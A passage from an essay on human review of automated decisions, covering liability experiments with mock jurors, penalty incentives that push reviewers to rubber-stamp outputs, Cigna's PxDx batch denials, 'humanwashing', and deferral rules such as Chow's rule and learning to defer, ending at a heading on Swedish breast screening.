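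The result changes if the user overestimates the AI. She puts too little effort into her own judgement, and the manufacturer can exploit her mistake because the price she pays doesn't reflect the AI's real errors. Obidzinski and Oytana show that moving some liability to the manufacturer can bring the AI's accuracy closer to the best level and, under certain conditions, lead the user to make more effort. Making the user fully liable therefore works well mainly when she knows how far to trust the AI, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many users don't.

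### How jurors treat disagreement with an AI

If other people punish disagreement with the machine, even a reviewer who can find errors and act on them may be better off agreeing with it. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice. Two groups of researchers have used mock jurors to find out whether liability encourages or discourages doctors from following it.

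*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) describes an online experiment with 2,000 US adults. According to HealthExec, each participant read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The doctor's decision harmed the patient in every story, and participants judged whether the doctor should be liable.

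Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability, but doctors who rejected its advice to give nonstandard care and gave standard care instead did not. Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Participants seemed to care both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI, and a doctor who receives nonstandard advice can satisfy only one of these.

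A doctor may think that the standard treatment is wrong for an unusual patient, even though the AI recommends it. If the patient is then harmed, a doctor who followed the AI has satisfied both of the jurors' concerns, while one who trusted her own judgement has satisfied neither.

But her own choice may be less likely to harm the patient, and unharmed patients rarely sue. The experiment couldn't measure this because the patient was harmed in all of its stories. In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer told Relias Media that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because overriding it could prevent harm.

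In the other experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), researchers presented more than 1,300 people with a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, said that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

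When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, Medicine@Brown (2025) reports. That fell to a third when they also learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. Error rates helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI too. They softened participants' judgement of a radiologist who had missed something the AI found, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

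A radiologist who doubts an AI's alarm therefore has a strong reason to accept it. If she dismisses a correct alarm, jurors will judge her more harshly than if there had been no AI. If she accepts a false one, the patient may get an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in a lawsuit.

When the AI finds nothing but the radiologist suspects a bleed, reporting it is safer for her, because agreeing with the AI could still lose her the case about half the time. The experiment suggests that legal exposure encourages radiologists to agree with the AI's alarms, but it doesn't show that agreeing with the AI is always safest.

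The same team later varied whether the radiologist read the images once or twice. About 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read them once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read them twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The jurors were judging a mistake that had already happened, so the second reading reduced the blame without improving that decision, though reading twice may well catch more errors in practice. If the first reading comes before the AI's answer, the procedure resembles the one in the heart-sound experiment, where it did not detectably improve accuracy.

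Doctors have more protection in real cases than in these stories. Most disputes never reach a jury, and a doctor who can show that she followed an accepted standard of care will often win no matter what jurors think of the AI. Doctors may still act on their fear of a lawsuit, even if it is exaggerated.

### When approval is the safer choice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision makers who face a penalty whenever they depart from a recommendation, such as a judge who is reluctant to overrule a recommendation to jail someone. The penalty makes them follow recommendations more often than they would if they treated them only as information.

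Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office has opened the file and now thinks a refusal is 60% likely to be wrong. If only accuracy mattered, she should reverse it. The table shows her expected penalty for each choice, in invented points, under five sets of rules.

| Penalty rule | If she confirms | If she reverses | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for any wrong decision | 6 | 4 | Reverse |
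| 4 for confirming a wrong refusal, 10 for reversing a right one | 2.4 | 4 | Confirm |
| The same, but doubled to 8 and 20 | 4.8 | 8 | Confirm |
| 10 for any wrong decision, plus 3 for every reversal | 6 | 7 | Confirm |
| 20 for any wrong decision, plus 3 for every reversal | 12 | 11 | Reverse |

Each figure is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. When a wrong decision always carries a penalty of 10 points, for example, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for confirming and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for reversing. The extra 3 points for a reversal could represent a long form to fill in, or time that counts against the reviewer's daily target.

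If the penalties are 4 and 10, the office forgives mistakes that she shares with the software more readily than mistakes she makes by overruling it. She then does best by approving a refusal that she believes is probably wrong. Doubling both penalties doesn't help, because it leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If confirming a wrong refusal costs *w* and reversing a right one costs *v*, she should confirm whenever the chance that the refusal is wrong is below:

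*v* / (*w* + *v*)

With penalties of 4 and 10, that is 10/14, or about 71%.

The last two rows give the objection more support. When the burden of a reversal is fixed, raising the penalty for all wrong decisions from 10 to 20 makes reversing the safer choice again. Greater exposure can therefore improve her decision if the office penalises both kinds of error equally. But the office could get the same result more easily by abolishing the form.

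Penalties can also make reviewers more likely to disagree with the software. Claimants seldom appeal against awards they should not have received, so a caseworker may find it safer to reverse doubtful refusals. A professional may also worry about looking unnecessary if they never disagree with the software.

Software can compensate for some of this. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* considers a system that gives one of two recommendations. Under certain assumptions, if departing from one of them becomes worse for the reviewer, the system should give that recommendation less often. In the benefits office, the software would need stronger evidence before recommending refusal. This would reduce the harm from the penalties but not remove it.

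In all five rows, the caseworker has already found a reason to doubt the refusal. If she had seen only the summary and the score of 62%, she would put the chance of an error at 38%, and confirming would be the safer choice under every rule in the table.

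## Why keep a reviewer who does not improve the decision?

A caseworker who always finds it safer to confirm the AI system's decisions will change almost none of them, and the office still has to pay her. It might keep her because her approval is useful, for instance to satisfy a rule or reassure the public. Or it might keep her because it owes claimants something besides an accurate decision, such as a hearing.

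### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some insist that an official can overrule it, and some demand that the official's involvement be "meaningful". His argument against them has four steps:

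1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this.
3. The policies therefore leave the algorithm's flaws in place, while giving everyone a false sense of security about using it.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility, because a person was supposed to be overseeing it.

The second step is mostly right, but "can't" is too strong. Reviewers miss many errors in most experiments, yet the endoscopists in the colorectal study improved on their AI, and the VA's staff seem to have corrected more errors than they introduced. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that nobody should assume reviewers will catch errors until somebody has tested whether they do, and this premise is enough for most of Green's argument.

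The third step is harder to prove because it depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight policy. Suppose a council plans to vote against the benefits software but changes its mind when officials promise that a caseworker will check every doubtful refusal. Then the promise of oversight got a flawed system approved. But if the agency would have bought the software anyway and run it without caseworkers, the policy didn't cause the adoption and may have prevented a few bad refusals.

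The fourth step applies more to vendors than to agencies, because a reviewer's approval can move some legal liability away from the vendor but rarely away from the agency that employs the reviewer. The agency may still escape some public blame.

Doctors have made a similar complaint. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that requiring clinicians to approve AI outputs shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors. In his example, a specialist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may get unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and may face liability if the AI is right, while the developer faces neither problem.

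Governments are still adopting such rules. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the US states building frameworks for public-sector AI that include human review. Spatola warns that oversight could become "procedural theater" if agencies don't give reviewers the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

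### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations use the reviewer to make a system look safe. It compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company uses flattering environmental language to distract from a product's drawbacks.

The phrase "human in the loop" makes sense in robotics, where sensors send readings to an operator, who sends back instructions that change what the machine does next. A benefits decision has no such loop, because the caseworker's click sends out a letter and doesn't change how the software reads the next file. In everyday use, a colleague who is "in the loop" has only heard what is going on. An organisation can use the phrase to suggest that a person controls the system when she only receives information from it.

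Law can encourage companies to keep a reviewer who does not improve the decision. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role. That gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. They conclude that if the person has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. This conclusion is a bit hasty, because an office that has never measured what its caseworkers add is careless but may not be trying to mislead anyone. The caseworkers may also be there for a reason unrelated to accuracy. The paper has no new data, so it can't show how common humanwashing is.

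But the questions are good, and the benefits office would struggle to answer them. A claimant who reads in the refusal letter that a member of staff considered the claim will probably assume that person read their medical file.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal documents, doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours.

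PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match, the system marks it for refusal and a doctor signs off on the refusal in a batch with others. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

The system made small claims worth refusing. An ordinary refusal needed a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. Staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Paying a doctor to open each file could easily have cost more than that.

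Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, nobody would look again at about 285,000 of 300,000 refusals.

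Alan Muney, who designed PxDx, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, that unneeded care makes insurance more expensive for everyone, and that manual reviews would require hiring many more doctors. If the list is medically sound, a doctor who opened every file would rarely change the result. His defence is a reasonable argument for automatic refusals, but it doesn't explain why a doctor should sign them. The obvious explanation is that state rules and Cigna's own policies called for a doctor.

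Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews never deny care because they happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give ProPublica further details. In *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Hilton quotes a later statement that only "a small subset" of services goes through PxDx.

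Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using the system. The judge rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), holding that the plan's plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide even if a medical director "pushes the button".

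The ruling doesn't establish what Cigna did, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. He found that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. The court dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The schedule in the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) puts the trial on 30 November 2027.

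The documents don't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one, which is strong evidence that they didn't make the decisions more accurate, but a refusal that nobody reviewed may still be correct.

### Blaming the computer

An official can also use the machine as an excuse. If the claimant phones the benefits office about the refusal, the caseworker can say that the computer scored the claim "ineligible" and there was little she could do. If a journalist asks her manager about the same claim, the manager can say that a trained caseworker made the decision. Both are partly right, but neither will defend the refusal as their own choice.

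SCHUFA, the German credit agency, used the manager's argument when it said that lenders made the decisions. Green discusses a similar arrangement at Austria's public employment service, which described its predictions about job seekers as a "second opinion" for its advisers. An adviser who denies someone a training course could point to the prediction, and the service could tell critics that its advisers decide.

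These cases show how officials could avoid taking responsibility for a decision, but not how often they do. The excuse may not work very well on outsiders. In Avery's bail experiment, people held a judge more responsible for following an AI than for following a human expert. The excuse could still work on a claimant who has no lawyer and gives up after one phone call.

### What an office owes people besides accuracy

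Even if the benefits software were right as often as the best caseworker, there would still be reasons to want a person involved in the decision. Green discusses several behind oversight policies, including official discretion, justice in the individual case and due process. But a caseworker who approves an output she can't check may not provide any of these.

A claimant has a strong moral case for being heard before the office refuses them, and in many places a legal right to it. The tribunal figures on oral evidence suggest that hearing people helps accuracy, but even if the office reached the right answer without listening to a claimant, most people would think it had wronged them by refusing to listen.

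Pressing "Confirm" doesn't satisfy this duty, because the caseworker has only read a summary of some documents and hasn't heard from the claimant, who may not know she exists until the letter arrives. To hear the claimant, she would have to speak to them, or at least read what they wrote, before the decision and with the power to change it. It's less clear whether a claimant who explains their situation to a chatbot has been heard, because their account might change the score, but no person has had to consider it.

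Sometimes the law or a contract gives a decision to a particular official. Citizens can vote out the government that appointed her, or a licensing board can discipline her, but they can't do either to software. Whether her approval is enough depends on whether the rule requires her authority or her own judgment. Ministers sign thousands of letters they haven't studied, and this is usually acceptable because the rule requires their authority and other people have done the thinking. The plans in the Cigna case required the medical director's own determination, so the judge found that pushing a button wasn't enough.

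An organisation could try to solve this by having the official approve the rule instead of each case. Cigna's doctors could have examined the PxDx list closely once a year and taken responsibility for it, which would have been a better use of 100 hours than signing 300,000 refusals. But the patients' plans required a decision by a medical director, so Cigna would have had to change the plans first.

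Mercy is a different kind of reason to keep a reviewer, because it can justify departing from the correct answer. Suppose a claimant filed a form three days late because they were in hospital, and the rules contain no exception. "Ineligible" is the correct output, but a humane caseworker might still want to pay the claim. An office that measures her decisions against the rules would record this as a wrongful override. It should therefore count decisions made out of mercy separately, because otherwise measuring accuracy will discourage caseworkers from making them.

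The caseworker has a "Reverse" button, so in principle she could show mercy. But she would need to know why the form was late, and the half-page summary doesn't mention the hospital. She would also need permission to make exceptions. Maryland's rules for group health plans include something like this, since they require an insurer's doctors to be flexible as well as objective. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

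The usual objection to mercy is that it's unfair, because one claimant gets a kind caseworker and another gets a strict one. The unfairness is real, and people who are good at explaining themselves probably benefit most. The office could reduce the unfairness by publishing the grounds for exceptions and making caseworkers record which one they used. But once a ground is clear enough to write down, the software could often apply it too, so the caseworker is most useful for hardships nobody thought to write down.

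People also want someone to complain to, and the signature at the bottom of the letter tells the claimant where to send a complaint. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes outsiders' need to understand the reasons for a government decision from their need to identify who is responsible for it. The caseworker who signs the letter can't explain the reasons because she doesn't know them. Her signature also misleads the claimant about who is responsible, since she didn't choose the software or the four-minute limit.

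Complaints can go to someone other than the person who approved the decision. The office could name a complaints officer who can open the file, explain the refusal and reopen the claim. This would probably serve claimants better than giving them the caseworker's name, and nobody would have to press "Confirm" on each claim. The officer would need enough time for each complaint, or the office would have the same problem with complaints that it had with claims.

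An office may also keep reviewers so that somebody still knows how to decide claims if the software fails or the vendor goes bankrupt. This reason does concern accuracy, but of future decisions. Approving outputs is poor practice for deciding claims, though, because a caseworker who only reads summaries may never learn to find a rheumatologist's letter in 140 pages. Spatola reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and then had trouble noticing even obvious errors.

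Caseworkers would keep their skills better if they decided some claims from the full file without the software. If each caseworker decided one claim in twenty this way, the office would have to pay for the extra hours, but it would have staff who could take over from the software. It would also learn how its caseworkers compare with the software, which it can't learn from their approvals of the software's decisions.

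### Should agencies have to show evidence first?

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only if they were approved.

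The proposal sensibly puts responsibility on the senior officials who choose the software and set the time limits. They would have to defend those choices in public before any caseworker's name went on a decision. It would also have shown that the benefits office's plan was bad, since nobody could produce evidence that four minutes is long enough to check a 140-page file.

The strongest reply is that delay also hurts people. If the software would reduce errors or pay claimants sooner, every month of review leaves them with a worse system. Public procedures can be very slow. Caputo describes a revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles that changed one number, took three years and required processing 700,000 public comments.

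Whether a review is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the software is to be bad. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. Good software would prevent 400 errors a year, and bad software would add 400. A review takes one year and always identifies correctly whether the software is good. If it is good, the office makes 400 errors during the review that the software would have prevented. If it is bad and the office would otherwise have used it for three years before noticing, the review prevents 1,200 errors. Counting only errors, the review is worthwhile if the chance of bad software is above 25%.

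If the review took three months, delaying good software would add only 100 errors, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. So the objection applies mainly to slow reviews. It's also weaker where an agency would be slow to notice a bad system, as Australia's government was with Robodebt.

The example assumes that every error matters equally and that the review is never wrong. Neither is true, but people who oppose Green's proposal because of delay should still say how likely they think the software is to be bad and how long a bad system would run. An agency that can't say how long it would run has a good reason to want evidence first.

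In Green's two-stage process, getting public approval also takes longer than gathering evidence about the software and its reviewers. That evidence bears directly on whether the system works. Public approval can't establish an error rate, but it can settle whether people want their government to use software for this kind of decision. Years of public debate may be worthwhile for a system that helps decide who goes to prison, but even a month is hardly worthwhile for one that sorts an office's mail.

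Caputo suggests a compromise for American agencies. Courts would defer more to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards. The agency could reuse one audit across many decisions, but a large enough change to the model would trigger a new process. This might provide much of the evidence Green wants with less delay, although no court has tried it.

Under Green's proposal, an agency could still keep a reviewer for a reason other than accuracy, but it should have to show evidence for that reason too. If the benefits office says its caseworkers are there to hear claimants, it should be able to report how many they spoke to last year.

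## Which decisions should be passed on, and to whom?

An office that has to justify its review step also has to justify its deferral rule, which determines which decisions the system passes to a person. The benefits office escalates every claim that its software scores below 80%. It should be able to explain why it chose 80% rather than 60% or 95%, and why a caseworker is the right person to handle those claims.

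### Chow's rule

Computer scientists have studied such rules since at least 1970, when Chow examined the trade-off between a system's accuracy and how often it declines to answer, as Mozannar and Sontag recount in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Suppose an error costs 1 and a referral costs *d*. If the system's confidence is *p* and its scores are well calibrated, deciding alone costs 1 − *p* on average. Referral is cheaper when *d* is less than 1 − *p*, so Chow's rule refers a case when:

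*p* < 1 − *d*

The office's cut-off of 80% is therefore right if a referral costs a fifth as much as an error. If a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, the office should accept a cost of up to $200 per referral. If a referral costs only $50, the cut-off should be 95%.

The penalty *d* for referring a claim has to include the reviewer's mistakes as well as her time. If her time adds 0.05 and reviewers get 25% of referred claims wrong, *d* is 0.30 and the rule refers every claim scored below 70%. But the rule uses the same *d* for every claim, as if reviewers were equally good at all of them.

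### Comparing the system with the reviewer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give an example where this goes wrong. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should have answered despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues propose "learning to defer", in which the system also learns from data how well the person is likely to do on each case. They prove that the older approach is a special case of theirs, where the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

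Mozannar and Sontag derive the best possible rule when all errors cost the same and referral is free. It refers a case if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the system. With a referral cost of *k* and a reviewer who is right with probability *r*, the rule refers a case when:

*r* − *k* > *p*

Here *k* covers time and delay but not the reviewer's mistakes, because *r* already accounts for those.

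Suppose the benefits software rates two claims "ineligible" with 62% confidence. In claim A, two doctors examined the claimant in the same month and disagreed about whether the claimant can stand for long. The reviewer would be right 60% of the time on claims like this. In claim B, the family doctor's note is ambiguous, but the reviewer can phone the doctor and would be right 85% of the time.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
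|---|---|---|
| Software's confidence | 62% | 62% |
| Reviewer's chance of being right | 60% | 85% |
| Chow's rule with *d* = 0.30 | Refer, because 0.62 is below 0.70 | Refer, because 0.62 is below 0.70 |
| Learning to defer with *k* = 0.05 | Don't refer, because 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is below 0.62 | Refer, because 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, which is above 0.62 |

If the software decided both claims alone, the expected loss would be 0.38 + 0.38 = 0.76. Chow's rule reduces this to 0.65, and learning to defer reduces it to 0.58. Referring claim A uses the caseworker's time, lowers the chance of a correct decision from 62% to 60%, and puts her name on the result.

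To use this rule, the office has to predict the 60% and the 85% before anybody reviews the claims. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from past cases, using the known answers and the expert's decisions. The expert may have information that the software doesn't have, so the software has to predict from the file when that information will help. For claim B, a recent appointment and a working phone number might be enough to suggest that it will.

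These predictions will be rough. If the office had checked 100 past claims like B and found that reviewers were right on 85, the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 92%, and referral would be worthwhile throughout that range. If reviewers were right on 60 of 100 claims like A, the range would be about 50% to 70%, so the office couldn't be sure it was right not to refer A, but it could be fairly sure that a referral wouldn't help much.

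Training the software and the deferral rule together also helps when the software is too simple to handle every kind of claim. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple classifier trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and probably does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

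A deferral rule also affects fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, Madras and colleagues suggest that a less biased model should refer that group's cases less often. Sending more of a disadvantaged group's claims to a person helps the group only if that person treats its members better than the software does. Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision makers and partly synthetic data, so their results support the idea but don't show how well it works in a real office.

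The same comparison can help choose between reviewers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes and adds to research that extends learning to defer to cases with several experts. Suppose a medical specialist would be right 92% of the time on claim B, but her time costs 0.15. Her score is 0.77, below the caseworker's 0.80, so the caseworker should get the claim. For a claimant with a rare disease, the caseworker might be right 60% of the time and the specialist 90%. Their scores would be 0.55 and 0.75, so the specialist should get that claim.

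### What to do with claim A

Learning to defer leaves claim A with the software only because the software is slightly less likely than the caseworker to get it wrong. A refusal with a 38% chance of being wrong is still a poor decision, and the office has other options.

One option is to gather more evidence before anybody decides. Suppose an independent medical examination costs 0.10 and would make the decision right 90% of the time. The expected cost is then 0.20 (0.10 for the examination plus 0.10 for the remaining risk of error), compared with 0.38 for the software alone and 0.45 for the caseworker. Ordering the examination doesn't require anyone to judge the claim, so a clerk could do it, or the software could do it automatically whenever two medical reports conflict.

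Delaying the decision makes sense if useful evidence is already on its way, for example because the claimant is seeing a specialist next month. But the burden of waiting falls mostly on the claimant, who may have no other income, so the office might have to make interim payments. If no new evidence is coming, the claimant waits longer for a decision that is just as uncertain.

When more evidence is unavailable or too expensive, the office can apply a default that protects the claimant. Suppose it considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a wrong award. Refusing claim A then has an expected harm of 0.38 × 3 = 1.14, while awarding the benefit has an expected harm of 0.62, so the office should pay even though the claimant is probably ineligible. With these weights, it should refuse only when the chance that the claimant is ineligible is above 75%.

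This default is expensive because about 62 of every 100 awards for claims like A would go to people who don't qualify. The office could limit the cost by making the awards temporary, or it could decide that a wrong refusal is less than three times as bad as a wrong award. Either way, senior officials should set the default and publish it.

### Confident mistakes

Chow's rule and learning to defer both depend on the software's confidence, so neither is likely to refer an output to a reviewer if it is wrong but scored at 99%. Even with perfect calibration, about one in a hundred such outputs would be wrong. A caseworker who checked them all could still introduce more errors than she corrected, so the people affected by the wrong outputs would have to rely on an appeal.

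Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar cases without anyone noticing. Suppose the software gives 2,000 claims a confidence score of 90% and is right on 1,800 of them. The scores look perfect on average, but 100 of the claims could come from people with a rare disease, and the software could be right on only half of those and about 92% of the rest. Chow's rule with an 80% cut-off would refer none of the 100, because they all scored 90%.

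The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among the flawed assumptions behind human oversight. It warns that systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, because situations arise that nobody foresaw during design or testing. It cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system has no basis for flagging doubt about a truck it hasn't detected. Similarly, the rheumatologist's unread letter couldn't lower the benefits software's confidence. The claim reached a caseworker only because the score happened to be low for other reasons.

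The EDPS also discusses Babylon Health's symptom checker, which Britain's National Health Service used to advise patients on what care they needed. According to the EDPS, the health regulator found that the checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. The checker failed at routing patients as well as at diagnosis, because a patient it wrongly reassures may never see a doctor.

For a welfare system, the EDPS recommends alerting a person when a case doesn't fit the expected criteria, for example when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. A rule like this can work even if the confidence score is wrong. If the benefits office escalated every file with an unreadable page, the rheumatologist's letter would have triggered a review whatever the score. But somebody has to think of each problem in advance to write a rule for it. The EDPS also wants systems to show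 reviewers confidence scores, but that will help only where the scores are reliable.

### One threshold, very different workloads

Small technical choices can change which outputs a rule sends to a human reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* tested eight ways of setting up GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 topics. The setups differed in details like whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning first. All eight agreed with human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. The study then applied the same hypothetical rule to each setup, flagging any output with a score below 0.99 for human review.

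The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one setup and 41.0% under another, although the two setups were almost equally accurate. On 1,200 questions, that is about 11 reviews under the first setup and about 490 under the second.

Under the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. The rest agreed with the human coders 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. The score was therefore useful, but the rule missed about a third of the apparent errors. In the setup where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, nearly every output scored close to one. The rule flagged only 0.9% of those outputs and missed almost all of the apparent errors.

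Part of this difference may come from how the study extracted the scores. When the model reasoned first, the extracted score could come from a point before the final answer, so it might not measure confidence in that answer. The scores also weren't calibrated, and the human coders may sometimes have been wrong. But an office could make the same mistake in extracting scores, and its managers would see only that the system rarely asked for help.

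Referring cases on which several setups disagree would not solve the problem. The eight setups disagreed on 291 questions. On another 191, all eight gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. This rule would have referred none of those 191 questions.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how many cases they are sent. Suppose a caseworker is right on 85% of claims like B when she has an hour for each, which allows her eight a day. If the office sends her 16 a day, she has half an hour for each, and her accuracy might fall to 60%. She would then get 9.6 of the 16 right on average. If the office sent her only eight and left the other eight to the software, which is right on 62% of them, an average of 11.8 of the 16 decisions would be right. The deferral rule should therefore use her accuracy at the workload the rule creates.

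The EDPS describes software used in Poland between 2014 and 2019 that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Researchers have begun to include workload in their methods for deciding which cases to pass to experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), for example, cites work on controlling how cases are shared among experts and on deferral when conditions change over time.

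### Automate, assist or leave it to a person?

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the information she gets from the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to account for this and tested it on fact-checking.

The researchers use an AI that gives each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers show people this probability and measure *V*(*x*), the share of statements people classify correctly at each value of *x*. If *V*(*x*) is higher than the AI's own accuracy, a person should decide with the AI's help. Otherwise, the AI should decide alone.

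The method doesn't require anyone to know why people perform as they do. If they check less when the AI seems sure, or trust themselves too much, *V*(*x*) already includes the effect. The method can also predict how well people would do under arrangements nobody has tried, provided their accuracy depends only on the probability they see.

In the first stage, 1,501 people in the US each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and a link to a Google search, and they earned more for accurate answers. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, its own answer was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, people did worse than if they had copied its answer. People and GPT-4o were equally accurate at probabilities of 33% and 69%, so the method left statements between those values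 to people and automated the rest.

The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
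| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. Giving people the final say on every statement produced slightly worse results, while giving them only the uncertain statements improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone. Compared with having people review everything, it also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero.

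People relied on the AI too little in this experiment, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%, but the researchers found that this only modestly reduced the quality of people's information.

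The last two rows of the table are statistically indistinguishable, so the AI's probability did little to help people on the statements where the AI was unsure. If that also held in the benefits office, the office could hide "ineligible, 62%" from the caseworker without making her less accurate, and the score could not anchor her judgment. But she would need enough time to work from the file.

Average accuracy again overstated how well people would do on the cases they were given. People without the AI's probability were right on 68.9% of all statements, but the method predicted 64% on the uncertain ones that the AI left to them, and the results of the second stage were consistent with that prediction. The method's other predictions were also mostly accurate, though its estimate for people who decided everything without the AI was about two percentage points too low, probably because statements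 that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people.

An office couldn't copy the cut-offs of 33% and 69%, because the participants were members of the public checking simple facts, they learned the right answer after each statement, and the AI was an older model without internet access. A better AI would probably decide more of the statements alone.

An office that used only the confidence score would also treat claims A and B alike. If they were equally common, reviewers would be right on 72.5% of claims scored at 62%, so the office would refer both types. Agarwal and colleagues note that *V* can be estimated separately for different kinds of case. The benefits office could do this for claims with conflicting medical reports and claims where a doctor is available by phone, and would then refer only the second type.

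### Breast screening in Sweden

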